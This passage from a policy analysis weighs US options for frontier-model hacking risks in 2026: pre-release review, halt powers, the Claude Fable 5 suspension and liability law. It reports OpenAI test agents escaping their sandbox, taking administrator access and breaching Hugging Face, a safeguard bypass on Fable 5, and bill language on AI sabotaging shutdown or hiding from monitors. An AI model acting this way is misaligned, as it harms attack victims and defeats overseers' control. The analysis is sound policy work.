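Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes the draft's "duty of care", which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Negotiators also aimed to let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court. In return for these duties, states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain AI risks. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products.

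Under a power to block, developers can release a model unless the government acts, so only the models that worry officials have to wait. Defenders lose less time than they would if the government reviewed every covered model. But officials have to notice the danger themselves and be ready to defend their decision in court.

Within a day of the first news, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the senators disagreed on how far to go. Cruz publicly described the purpose as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which leaves out hacking. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models. On 14 September Trump said that existing powers were adequate, suggesting that he wouldn't sign new rules. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the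 talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the election. The talks had not led to a law by December.

The next Congress may be more receptive to government review before release. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that seven of the 26 founding members of a House group formed on 19 November are Republicans. The group wants "targeted" measures, and a review limited to the most powerful models might qualify, though Trump could still veto a bill requiring one.

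### Who reviews, and what needs a review

The choice of reviewer affects both the quality of a review and how much people trust it. The NSA knows how attacks work, but it also exploits software flaws for espionage. A model that finds such flaws would be useful to it, and it might prefer to keep some of them secret from the companies that could fix them. The NSA's own secrets have also leaked, and the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, used an exploit the agency had developed. An agency that held the parameters of several frontier models would be an obvious target.

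A civilian reviewer would avoid part of this conflict. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would put NIST in charge of testing, according to Crowell & Moring. NIST is easier for the public to question but knows less about secret attacks. The Department of Energy, which Hawley and Blumenthal chose, has scientists with security clearances and a long history with weapons. In *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), licensed private verifiers would assess safety plans but wouldn't decide whether a model could be released. In a joint review, the NSA could run the classified tests while a civilian agency made the release decision.

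The definition of "substantial modification" may affect developers more than the length of a review. If it covers every round of further training, developers will have to hold back small improvements and even safety repairs for review. If it covers only large changes to the model's parameters, a developer could release a less capable version and strengthen it later without another review.

A model can also become more dangerous without any change to its parameters. For example, the risk would rise considerably if OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra's restricted cyber functions to everyone. A definition based on effects would handle such cases better. It could exempt urgent safety repairs but require a new review when a model's hacking scores rise by a stated amount or when the developer loosens its safeguards.

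Gottheimer's bill probably doesn't cover models used only inside a company, because the review comes before release or deployment to users. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack would never have come up for review. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a lighter approach in the Great American AI Act, the draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of. Under that draft, large developers' published plans would have to cover decisions about using models internally.

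Mandatory review is difficult to extend to internal use. A developer has to run a model to learn what it can do, so a rule against running it before review would also stop the tests that a reviewer needs. A workable rule could allow tests in strict isolation and require a review before the model acts as an agent on the developer's ordinary networks. Enforcing this rule would require inspectors inside the company, since nobody outside can see when internal use begins.

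### What drug approval can teach

The United States once approved new drugs by default. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected or postponed the date to as late as 180 days after the application.

In September 1960 a company asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety evidence inadequate. She repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, and each resubmission started a new 60-day review period. She still hadn't approved the drug in late 1961, when doctors in Europe and Australia linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States.

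Kelsey could delay her decision because she could restart the review clock. A reviewer under Gottheimer's bill would run out of time after 60 days unless the regulations let the NSA reject an incomplete submission. Thalidomide still reached some Americans without approval, because the company had given tablets to more than a thousand doctors as part of a supposed trial. In 1962, Congress required companies to get FDA approval before selling a drug and gave the agency more control over trials.

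Requiring the FDA to actively approve each drug before sale led to long delays. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that Americans were getting useful drugs years after Europeans, and estimated that one heart drug, practolol, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol turned out to cause serious damage to the eyes and abdomen in some patients, which weakens his example. People with AIDS also protested in the 1980s that they were dying while the FDA deliberated.

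Congress responded in 1992 by charging drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the FDA agreed to review deadlines in return. The FDA now aims to decide on most standard applications within ten months and on priority ones within six, plus 60 days at the start for drugs with new active ingredients. If it misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001.

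In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) calculated that faster access to drugs under the FDA's fee system saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe cut that gain by no more than about 56,000 years. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times, though FDA staff disputed the data. If the effect is real, a deadline can push reviewers into approving a product they haven't finished examining.

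The painkiller Vioxx shows how much harm a mistaken approval can do. The FDA approved it in 1999 after a priority review, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. A team led by David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

The history supports fees and extra reviewers more clearly than it supports any particular deadline. It is also a limited guide to AI. The FDA judges a drug on years of clinical trials, while a model's examiners would have only weeks and much less established tests. A drug mainly endangers the patients who take it, and they can weigh the risk with a doctor. People attacked with a hacking model have usually not agreed to any risk, which strengthens the case for review. But a drug often stays useful for decades, while a rival may overtake a model within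 months, so a 60-day wait uses up much more of the model's commercial life.

### Capacity, capture and secrecy

Opponents doubt that the government could staff such reviews. Few people can judge a frontier model's hacking ability, and AI companies pay them far more than agencies do. The administration has also curbed CAISI, its main testing unit. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators want more than $60 million for critical hiring at CISA, but that is a separate agency that wouldn't review models.

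Supporters can answer that few companies build frontier models and that officials have already reviewed at least one, Astra, under the voluntary framework. Fees like those in the drug system could pay for reviewers without waiting for annual appropriations. The objection still counts against a law that imposes the deadline before enough reviewers are hired, especially one that lets companies release unreviewed models once the deadline passes.

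Capture could occur if large developers shape the criteria to suit their own models, or if reviewers go easy on companies where they hope to work. Limiting the review to the most powerful models would spare small firms. A ban on moving straight from the agency to a developer would reduce the second risk, but it would also make recruitment harder. An agency funded by developers' fees may also come to regard them as its customers, as critics have long said of the FDA.

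The government could also misuse a mandatory review to punish a company. The administration that blacklisted Anthropic on national security grounds in a dispute over military uses would have power over the timing of Anthropic's releases. The bill's best protections against this are a fixed deadline and release by default, which stop officials from holding up a company indefinitely but also let dangerous models through when reviewers are overloaded. If companies could appeal to a court, as the senators planned, Congress could require explicit approval before release with less risk of abuse. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, though they tend to defer to the government on national security.

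Secrecy makes both kinds of capture harder to detect. LaCasse reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the administration to release information about its voluntary framework, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the text. A mandatory review run by the NSA could provoke the same dispute with more at stake. Commerce would normally have to publish draft regulations for comment, but federal law exempts military matters, and officials might claim that exemption. Congress could rule out the exemption in the statute and require the NSA to publish the date of each submission, whether the agency took the extension, and whether it recommended changes or missed its deadline, without revealing the tests.

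## The case for a power to halt a model

Supporters of a halt power would let developers release models without waiting for a review, and have the government step in only when one turns out to be dangerous. Most models would reach defenders straight away, as they would under the power to block that the senators discussed.

People also learn a lot about a model in its first days of use. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several outside firms spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Within two days of the launch, Amazon's chief executive had reportedly warned the White House about a way to bypass them. Officials will need a way to deal with what people discover after a review, however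 long the review lasts.

In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Mark Beall, who runs the advocacy group the AI Policy Network, says, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He expects developers who can shut down their agents to win customers whom their competitors can't. That may well be true when the customer is a bank deciding whether to let an agent handle payments. It is less clear that a developer gains customers when an official can also shut down its agents.

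A power to halt a model helps only if someone notices the danger in time and knows whose model is responsible. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own model on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, so an order issued then could not have prevented it. A team at OpenAI first noticed in late May that agents had reached the internet. An order at that point might have prevented the attack, but no official knew about the escape. The case for a halt power therefore depends partly on the case for reporting near misses.

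### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill's text, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sets two main tests for coverage:

- the computing used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices;
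- the company offers the system to others, for example as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

The word "it" in the revenue test is ambiguous. If "it" means one model, the law would not cover a new model until at least the following January, because the model earned nothing the year before. If "it" means all of a company's large models together, the leading developers would probably be covered from the start. The Secretary could settle this by rule, since the bill requires the department to update its definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

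Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to require covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users and suspend individual accounts. It would also have to consider gentler steps, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. This part of the bill is useful even if the government never issues an order. In July OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters, and a shutdown procedure may not work if it runs through machines the agents control.

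A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. The bill lists four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something that its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
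- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, and find that one of these incidents has happened. The company must then take any proportionate step the Secretary orders, up to a full shutdown. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Penalties run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order.

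All four kinds of incident count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. ExploitGym was a structured test, so the Hugging Face breach would not have counted, even though the agents pursued a goal OpenAI never gave them. Under the bill, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the breach, and the Secretary would have had no power to act on it. The prototype behind most of the attack would also have failed the coverage tests, because OpenAI didn't offer it to anyone.

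The Secretary might argue that the test ended once the agents left the sandbox, since Hugging Face's servers were not a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that the agents were still trying to pass their test. The drafters probably didn't have such a case in mind, because the copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. Congress could fix the problem by excluding only what stays inside the test environment. The department can't make that change itself because its power to update definitions doesn't cover the definition of an incident.

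Outside tests, the bill's definitions are very broad. Read literally, they would treat a shopping agent that started to buy something nobody wanted as a loss-of-control scenario, for which the bill sets no minimum harm. An order has to be proportionate, so the Secretary could hardly shut down a model over that, but the company might still have to report it.

### Anthropic's proposal to involve a judge

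Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. The Decoder reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the Federal Aviation Administration as an example to follow in a June 2026 essay, arguing that AI models should pass technical inspections before release, as aircraft do.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published the same month, offers several options for doing this. Under one, an agency could act if a developer skipped a required evaluation, hired an unsuitable evaluator or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if an assessment found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

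The framework also suggests limits on the agency, which might have to sue for these remedies and might have to rely on the listed violations instead of its own view of the risk. For emergencies, the framework suggests provisional orders that lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them.

The draft bill that Anthropic later took to Congress is narrower. Politico revealed the draft on 16 October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* sets out its terms. To block a model's release or use, the government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model,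 and no other agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

Lieu's bill requires an incident to have happened already, though not always a harmful one, while Anthropic's allows a halt before any harm, but only to prevent a catastrophe. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed has caused damage on that scale. The threshold is still usable because a judge would consider what a model might do next, but officials would have to argue from a forecast, with no comparable attack to cite.

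Because the draft mentions internal use, a court order could probably cover an unreleased prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach. But to get an order in that case, the Commerce Department would have had to show that the agents were about to do something far worse than they had already done.

In The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, calls Anthropic's draft law "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, which gives the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power. Newsquawk, citing a Punchbowl report based on unnamed sources, says Anthropic also objected to an ongoing injunction power for the Commerce Department in the Senate's draft.

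Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high bar for halting models, because its own best models were halted four months before the draft became public. It had called for limits on officials' discretion before the halt, so the idea was not simply a reaction. But the framework referred to a "significant" risk, and the requirement that the risk be imminent came later.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

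On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

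Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then reported a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on Politico, says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House on 11 June. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the two sides' differing accounts of those hours on 12 June. An official describes hours of unsuccessful talks. An Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not explain. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

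The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. It did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Export law was poorly suited to the purpose, because an American criminal could do as much harm with a bypass as a foreign one.

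#### The government's reason

The Commerce Department has said little publicly about why it acted. Its letter to Anthropic warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain or deploy the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter gave no technical evidence for this legal ground, and a spokesperson declined Bloomberg's request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

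Unnamed officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, Fortune (2026) reports, and told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. If that was a reason for the order, the government was partly responding to how Anthropic behaved in the talks, which is a weaker ground for a halt than the danger of the model.

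#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could find without one. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier models, because no developer can make safeguards that never fail.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that less capable models, including the company's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws in tests. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they are specific enough for others to repeat. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already signed an open letter supporting Anthropic on 14 June.

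Lawyers had separate doubts about the legal basis. An expert Reuters consulted said the Commerce Department was using this power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for the first time. Export specialists said the regulations don't control remote access, which is how customers use a model like Fable 5. The Act also exempts the department's decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging an agency in court. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which left the legal question open.

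#### The fix

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. The company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported bypass in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company also says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, the case for the halt looks weaker.

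On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, quotes Lutnick as saying officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". No law requires a model to have the Commerce Secretary's approval, and the executive order Trump had signed ten days before the halt disclaimed any licensing requirement.

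Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for official tests. These promises went beyond repairing one safeguard, and a company whose best product is offline is in a poor position to refuse.

### What the suspension cost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, who lost access to it for nearly three weeks. They could still use Anthropic's older models, and few of them had probably come to depend on a model that was three days old. Halting a model that hospitals and banks had been using in their systems for a year would do much more damage. Lieu's bill partly addresses this by directing the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure.

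Defenders probably lost more than ordinary users. The order covered Mythos 5, the version meant for defenders, although the reported bypass concerned Fable 5. American partners waited two weeks to get Mythos 5 back, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for others, including partners abroad. Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published a count of the flaws that went unrepaired in that time, so the harm to security is unknown.

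After the suspension ended, users were left with a new classifier that Anthropic acknowledges blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The less capable Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead.

Companies also learned that an order could remove a model within hours. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. With such controls, a future order of this kind might cut off only foreign users, which would disrupt Americans less but be no better for anyone else.

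### The Fable case under the two bills

Lieu's office complains that the government "had to awkwardly use an export law" to stop Fable 5, and Anthropic wants a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Both want a statute so that the government doesn't have to improvise, but their bills would have handled the case very differently from the government and from each other.

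| | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What they must find | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | A covered incident has occurred | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured |
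| Speed | About a day after Amazon's warning | Same day, if the Secretary is ready | Depends on the court; possibly hours in an emergency |
| Company's challenge | Very limited in court | Reconsideration, then an appeals court; the order stays in force | Argues its case before the judge |
| Likely result for Fable 5 | Offline for nearly three weeks | No power to act | No order, on the public evidence |

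A reported bypass is not a covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act. No model had acted on its own, nobody is known to have used the bypass to do damage, and the Amazon researchers' work may have counted as red-teaming. The bill would therefore probably not have covered either of the two episodes that Lieu's office says it addresses.

If the Secretary had issued an order on 12 June anyway, Anthropic would have had until 14 June to ask for reconsideration and might have waited until 19 June for an answer, with the model offline throughout. Defying the order until 30 June would have exposed it to penalties of up to $360 million. The bill doesn't specify how strong the Secretary's evidence must be, and courts usually defer to an agency on technical questions of national security. A company with a good case could easily have its model offline for longer than Anthropic did.

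Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that the bypass created an imminent risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic's comparison with other models would have been strong evidence against that, unless the government had classified evidence to rebut it. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but they would have to decide a hard technical question in that time. Because the draft sets a high threshold, they would refuse the order in most doubtful cases.

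Despite its numbers, the draft's standard also leaves unclear how probable the harm has to be. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of enabling a $5 billion attack within a month. A judge who thinks the standard requires a likely attack would refuse to halt the model, while one who thinks it requires only a real risk might agree to halt it. A statute should specify the required probability, because officials will rarely be able to show that a catastrophe is more likely than not.

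A shared way of measuring bypasses would give judges and officials a firmer basis for their decisions. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The measure would score a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it requires and how easily others could find it. The dispute over Fable 5 was mainly about how far the bypass took an attacker beyond existing tools. A government laboratory could have tested this in a few days by trying the same tasks on other models.

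The provisional order in Anthropic's framework would suit such cases better than either bill. Officials could halt a model immediately on limited evidence, but the order would lapse unless they gave a judge stronger evidence within a fixed time. Under a seven-day limit, the government could still have stopped Fable 5 on 12 June, but it would have had to justify the halt by 19 June or let the model return then, 12 days sooner than it did. The limit would also make it harder for officials to use a halt as leverage for unrelated concessions.

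### Copies that nobody can recall

All of these designs depend on the developer still controlling the model. An order could require the developer of an open-weight model to take down the files and hosting companies to stop serving the model, but copies people had already downloaded would keep working. Stolen parameters would also keep working.

In August, Lieu told CNBC that Congress should pass the bill that year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already carrying out unauthorised hacks, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). That fairly describes the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, where a shutdown order could have worked.

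The limit matters more for misuse. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that Anthropic says found the same flaws as Fable 5, belongs to a Chinese family of open-weight models. Even if officials were right that those findings were dangerous, switching off Fable 5 could not have stopped anyone with a copy of Kimi from finding the same flaws. The government can prevent the spread of an open-weight model only before the developer publishes it.

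## The case for liability

A court can make a developer pay for the harm its model does, even when nobody can recall the model. A company that expects to pay for break-ins has a financial reason to isolate its tests properly, strengthen its safeguards and hold back a model that isn't ready. It can also release a safe model as soon as it is finished, because no official has to approve it first.

Under liability, a regulator does not have to predict which models will be dangerous or which precautions will work. Each company makes that judgement about its own models and can revise it as the technology changes. Damages also go to the victims, unlike fines under the state and EU safety laws. The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act, a liability bill, argue in a summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee that without liability, society pays for the companies' decisions.

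### Negligence and strict liability

Most American lawsuits over accidents rest on negligence. The victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the harm. Under a test that the federal judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose that closing a route out of a test environment costs $100,000 and cuts the chance of a $20 million break-in from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The precaution prevents $400,000 of expected harm, so a developer that skips it is negligent.

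Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. American courts apply this rule to blasting and some defective products, for example. The victim doesn't have to prove which precaution was missing, which helps when only the developer understands how its system works. The rule also gives companies a reason to do less of a risky activity. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, no matter how many tests it runs. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents too, so it may run fewer tests or release models more slowly.

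In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares a developer to a tiger owner who left the cage unlocked. His comparison describes negligence, but courts usually hold a tiger's owner liable even if the cage was properly locked. No American court appears to have decided whether AI agents that can hack should be treated the same way.

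### When liability works better than regulation

The economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations in 1984 for choosing between liability and safety regulation:

- liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks of their work and the cost of reducing them;
- regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause;
- regulation works better when a company might escape a lawsuit, for example because its victims can't tell who harmed them;
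- liability usually costs less to administer, because courts deal only with the cases where something went wrong, while regulators have to check everyone.

AI hacking meets some of the conditions that favor liability better than others. Developers know more than officials about their own models, and a few lawsuits would cost less than a permanent inspectorate. But a large attack could cause more damage than a developer can pay for, and the victims of a criminal who used a model may never learn which one. Liability is therefore better suited to accidents of limited size whose cause becomes known, such as the Hugging Face breach, than to catastrophes or hidden misuse.

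Shavell thought a government could use both regulation and liability, since regulation can set a minimum and liability can encourage companies to go further. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, takes a similar view. According to Lau and colleagues, its November plan for AI legislation combines liability rules with mandatory incident reporting and a power to halt the most dangerous models.

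### When a developer can't pay for the harm

An example shows why the second consideration matters so much. Suppose a precaution costs $30 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion harm from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It prevents $500 million of harm on average, so a company that had to pay for the whole harm would buy it.

Now suppose the company can pay at most $5 billion before it goes bankrupt. The precaution reduces its own expected payments by only $25 million, which is half a per cent of $5 billion. It would lose $5 million by buying the precaution, so it doesn't. Strict liability doesn't change this calculation. Under negligence law, a court would find the company careless, but the company could still pay at most $5 billion.

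The limit depends on everything the owners stand to lose, including the value of their shares. A developer valued at hundreds of billions of dollars has far more to lose than a start-up, so the problem is worst for new and poorly funded companies with powerful models.

Compulsory insurance would change the result. In this example, the company buys the precaution if somebody stands to lose more than $6 billion, because half a per cent of $6 billion is $30 million. If the law required insurance for the first $20 billion of harm, the precaution would reduce the insurer's expected payments by $100 million. An insurer that understood this would charge a lower premium to a company that took the precaution.

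Gabriel Weil, the law professor who prefers insurance to auditors hired by developers, would also use punitive damages to address harms too large to insure. When a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts could add damages for the larger risk. The company would then pay for that risk while it still had the money.

Suppose the precaution also halves the chance of a $10 million break-in, from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, and only one of the two events can happen. Without the precaution, the $95 billion that the company could never pay is an expected loss of $950 million. Small break-ins happen 20 per cent of the time, so a court would have to add $4.75 billion to each award to collect that amount on average.

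| Rule added to the example | How much the precaution saves the company or its insurer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance for the first $20 billion | 0.5% of $20 billion | $100 million |
| $4.75 billion in punitive damages after a small break-in | $25 million, plus 10% of $4.76 billion | $501 million |
| Punitive damages limited to nine times the victim's loss | $25 million, plus 10% of $100 million | $35 million |

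American courts would almost certainly reject an award of $4.75 billion for a $10 million loss. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional. Even under that limit, the company in the example would still have just enough reason to buy the precaution. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, so the law would have to change for Weil's proposal to cover a developer that was careless.

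Both remedies depend on someone estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Insurance moves that task from officials to insurers, who have a stake in getting it right but few past losses to learn from. Schwarcz and Wolff, who studied the record of cyber insurance, doubt that liability and insurance will do as much for AI safety as supporters expect. Insurers can also refuse to cover the largest risks. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its members' cyber policies to exclude some state-backed attacks. A policy for AI developers with a similar exclusion might not have covered the GTG-1002 campaign.

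### Obstacles in hacking cases

When a criminal uses a model to attack someone, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm. Courts often accept that someone else's deliberate crime relieves a defendant of liability, unless the defendant should have foreseen the crime and guarded against it. Developers now publish reports on how attackers misuse their models, which makes it hard for them to call such attacks unforeseeable. But a developer with good safeguards could still show that it took reasonable care.

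The victim also has to prove that the model made a difference. Attackers rarely say which model they used, and the records are on the developer's servers or, for an open-weight model, on the attacker's machine. Even if the victim gets the records, the developer could argue that another model would have worked just as well, much as Anthropic did over Fable 5.

Contracts block some of the remaining claims, because software companies usually disclaim or cap their liability to customers. A stranger whom a model attacks hasn't agreed to those terms, but courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses caused by negligence. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied that rule to businesses that lost income because of a huge gas leak. A court might treat some of Hugging Face's repair costs as purely financial losses.

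The problem of the intervening criminal doesn't arise when a developer loses control of an AI system, because nobody outside the developer directed the attack. California's AB 316, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, also bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". DLA Piper (2025) notes that the company can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable, and that it is unclear how courts will interpret the ban.

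### Computer crime law and intent

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, fits these accidents badly. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who build models to commit crimes, a standard that would exclude an accident in testing.

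Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests a way around this. One part of the Act covers reckless damage, and a company that switches off a model's safeguards but leaves it connected to a network might be reckless. However, that part also requires that someone intentionally accessed the computer, and recklessness is enough only for the resulting damage. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that an AI agent's intention counts, or that OpenAI's decision to run the test was intentional access.

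The Act also lets victims sue for damages, but not over the negligent design of software. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers a complaint about a badly built model or test environment.

Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a Senate bill to extend the Act to those who operate AI agents. It would need careful drafting, because a law that made every unauthorised action by an agent a crime could expose a small business to prosecution if its shopping assistant opened the wrong page. It seems better to use civil liability for carelessness and reserve prosecution for operators who knew that an attack was likely and went ahead.

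### Legal action after the 2026 breaches

The first organised legal response to the Hugging Face breach came from 15 state attorneys general, all Republicans. Their letter to Sam Altman of 3 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), said that OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy. It asked the company to:

- preserve 11 categories of records, covering the breach, earlier break-ins and the notes that agents had left for one another;
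- protect employees who report wrongdoing;
- stop all tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it can show that it runs them safely.

The letter is a warning and makes no claim for damages. Its demand to stop testing also has a drawback, because OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. According to Khaleej Times, OpenAI said it took the letter seriously and would share its technical report.

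LASST, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It alleges that the company broke California's anti-hacking law and wants a court order to prevent further attacks. OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

LASST was not itself hacked. It bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent dealing with the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so LASST's argument has some chance, but OpenAI will probably contest it.

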